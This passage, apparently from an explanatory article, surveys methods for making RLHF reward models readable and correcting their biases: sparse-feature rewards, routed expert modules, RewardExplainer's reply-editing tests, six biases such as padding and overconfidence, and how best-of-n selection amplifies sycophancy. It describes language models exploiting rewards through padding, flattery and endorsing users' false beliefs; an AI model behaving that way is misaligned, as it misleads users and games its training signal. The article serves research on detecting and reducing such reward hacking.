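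The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply. Nobody can check all the weights, but a reader can list the few dozen features that contributed most to one score. A designer can also change a feature's weight without affecting replies in which that feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of a group of safety features, rewards on the targeted data shifted as intended and other rewards barely changed. Reducing a preference for length would be harder if many features respond to long replies.

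SARM needs only ordinary preference labels, but the feature descriptions it produces are less reliable than those a designer chooses and trains for. In a later comparison, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each description predicted which new examples would activate its feature. The average correlation was only 0.06 on one dataset and 0.16 on another.

The two groups also disagree about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM outperformed conventional reward models. But when Wang, Mu and colleagues trained SARM on a different dataset for *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), it correctly predicted 75.7% of preferences, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary reward model. The different datasets may explain part of the disagreement.

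### Expert modules

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* examines rewards that combine several scoring modules, called experts. A router reads the prompt and decides how much weight each expert gets:

r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + π₂(x) r₂(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

The weights π add up to 1. The formula looks like the concept bottleneck's, but nobody assigns each expert a subject. The model learns the experts from preference labels, and a person or a language model names them afterwards.

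With ordinary training, the router spreads its weight almost evenly and the experts score replies in similar ways, so the experts have no distinct roles to name. Wang and colleagues therefore added three training penalties. The first pushes the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt, the second keeps all the experts in use across prompts, and the third discourages the experts from giving similar scores.

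They tested this on questions from Reddit in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model had five experts and never saw the category labels. For each expert, they took the 50 test prompts with the highest router weights and counted how many belonged to the expert's main category:

| | Ordinary experts | Experts with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Top prompts in the expert's main category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
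| Expert's advantage over the average expert in that category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Preferences predicted correctly | 72.9% | 70.2% |

For example, the router sent a question about a neighbour's noise complaints almost entirely to an expert for professional advice. The penalties reduced overall accuracy by 2.7 points, mainly because the router often failed to choose the best expert in broad categories.

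The figure in the first row can be high even when the experts are useless. In one run with different penalty strengths, it reached 92%, but the router sent nearly every prompt to the same expert. A designer should also check how often each expert is used.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the experts affect the reward as their names suggest. They trained on data in which the preferred reply depends on a stated quality, such as clarity or creativity, and then removed that statement from the prompts. For each quality, they found the expert most associated with it and increased its weight. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the comparisons that the model had got wrong without it. Randomly chosen experts also changed many answers, but the matching experts did better.

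These names describe prompts. An expert called "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" scores replies to mathematics problems, but the name doesn't reveal whether it prefers a correct proof or a long one. *Beyond Routing Weights* addresses this by ranking pairs of replies by the expert's contribution to the decision:

contribution of expert k = π_k(x) × |r_k(x, first reply) − r_k(x, second reply)|

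An expert with a router weight of 0.9 that scores the two replies 0.1 apart contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.2 that scores them 2 points apart contributes 0.4. A language model then reads the ten pairs to which an expert contributes most and describes which kind of reply that expert scores higher.

On a Reddit dataset, an expert agreed with the whole model on 93% of the pairs that this method ranked highest. But when Wang and colleagues removed the expert, the model's choice changed for only 7% of those pairs. On a larger mixed dataset, the figures were 97% and 1.3%. The other experts would usually have made the same choice, so deleting an expert with an undesirable preference may not remove that preference from the model.

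### Editing replies to test a stated reason

*RewardExplainer* tests explanations of a reward model's scores by changing the replies instead of the model. In one example, a reward model scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 2.4 to a short reply that answered 4, and 4.8 to a step-by-step reply that answered 24. One proposed reason for the higher score was the step-by-step explanation. Adding such steps to the short reply raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the step-by-step reply lowered its score by 3.6.

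He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use tests like this to train a language model that explains reward models:

1. The reward model scores two replies to the same prompt.
2. The explainer proposes reasons for the higher score, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".
3. Another language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
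4. The reward model scores the edited replies. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
5. The explainer trains on pairs of reasons, learning to prefer those that passed over those that failed.

Before the fifth step, the explainer had learned only to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs of replies for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. These are the shares of reasons that passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a small language model:

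| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer before step 5 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

The feedback clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one test. With two larger explainers, the final results were between 38% and 45%. The tests are also lenient because a change of any size counts. If editing a reply moved its score up or down at random, a reason would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

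Reasons that failed the edits often still sounded right. On FsfairX, a judge given only the two replies and one of the trained explainer's reasons picked the higher-scoring reply 92% of the time, although only 48% of the reasons passed both edits. A reason can therefore describe a real difference between two replies even if that difference isn't what the reward model's scores depend on.

The edits are a source of error, because a language model that removes a warning from a reply may also make the reply shorter or less fluent. He et al. had two language models rate the quality of the edits in a sample of 50 pairs, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. But one rater was the model that had made the edits, and the edited replies may still differ in ways that only the reward model reacts to.

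### Six biases and a partial correction

He and colleagues then searched for biases. They kept a reason only if it passed both edits *and* the reward model had preferred a different reply from the one people preferred. For RM-Mistral, they started with 50 pairs of replies and ended up with six biases:

- padding a reply with repetition
- using formal or technical language to sound expert
- restating details from the prompt
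- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- sounding more definite than the evidence allows
- adding precise figures for uncertainty

The edit test shows only that the reward model gives a response a higher score when it states uncertainty. A person still has to judge whether that uncertainty is accurate and useful, or misleading because the language model made it up.

To correct the biases, He and colleagues rewrote the rejected reply in existing comparisons to include one of the biases. In the boiling-water example, they would have added padding to a wrong answer and kept the correct answer labeled as preferred. After filtering, they had 528 to 811 such pairs for each reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model further. As a control, they trained another copy on ordinary pairs only.

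| Reward model | Hacking test: original | Hacking test: ordinary data | Hacking test: targeted data | General test: original | General test: targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

The hacking test, RewardHackBench, measures whether a reward model resists replies that look good for superficial reasons. The targeted data gave the best result each time, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted data did not help with every bias, and Skywork's score on the flattery part of the test fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

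The method could also overcorrect. The biased reply is always the worse one in the targeted pairs, so the reward model might learn to penalise length instead of ignoring it. Including a few pairs in which the better reply is longer for a good reason would guard against this. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that some ordinary reward models markedly penalised longer replies when scoring mathematical reasoning, so a designer can't assume the bias always favours length.

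### Training a language model on the corrected reward

He and colleagues tested the corrections only on the reward models. They did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so their results don't show whether such a model would give replies with less padding or flattery.

The difference matters because optimisation can turn a small preference into a common behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user reveals in the prompt. One simple way to optimise against a reward model is to generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose 10% of a language model's replies are sycophantic, and the reward model scores these just above the others. With 16 replies, the chance that at least one is sycophantic, and is therefore kept, is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

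Some researchers have trained language models on rewards improved for purposes other than readability. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* aims to make a reward model less sensitive to length and sycophancy. In one test, it added a sycophantic opening to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, the preferred reply has the opening in 94% of the pairs where only one reply does. A reward model can therefore predict these labels well from the opening, which is another case of causal confusion. The paper also measures the win rates of language models during training on the reward. This is closer to the test that matters, but the method doesn't produce a reward that a person can read.

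Wang and colleagues trained language models on the reward from their expert modules, which are easier to inspect. They first used about 50 comparisons to adjust the router towards creativity or scientific rigour. They then trained one language model on the adjusted reward and another on the original, and had a third model judge the two models' replies to 200 prompts. The model trained on the adjusted reward won 53% of the comparisons on creativity and lost 45.5%. On scientific rigour, it won 52% and lost 44.5%. With 200 prompts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The adjustment was meant to suit a particular taste, so the experiment also did not test whether someone could find and remove a bias.

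The router's changes were also not always easy to interpret. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the reward towards innovativeness, the expert for questions containing "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise" gained the most weight. They consider such associations plausible, but a reader who saw only this change would probably not guess its purpose.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect features that make a reward model's preferences unstable, and to intervene without retraining the model. The paper leaves monitoring these features during language model training to future work.

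*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a more direct link between reading a reward and correcting it. Unlike an earlier reward model, which predicts a single positive reaction from users, its model predicts several readable behaviours at different points in the future. A designer can use these predictions to diagnose how a language model is exploiting the reward, then discourage this exploitation by giving individual behaviours a positive or negative sign.

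To test a correction for length, a designer could train two language models from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. People who don't know which model wrote which reply would judge correctness, while a program measures length. Some prompts should need a long answer, because a model that is always brief would look like a success on the others. The designer should also repeat the editing tests on the new model's replies, because a model that no longer gains from padding may have started restating the prompt instead.
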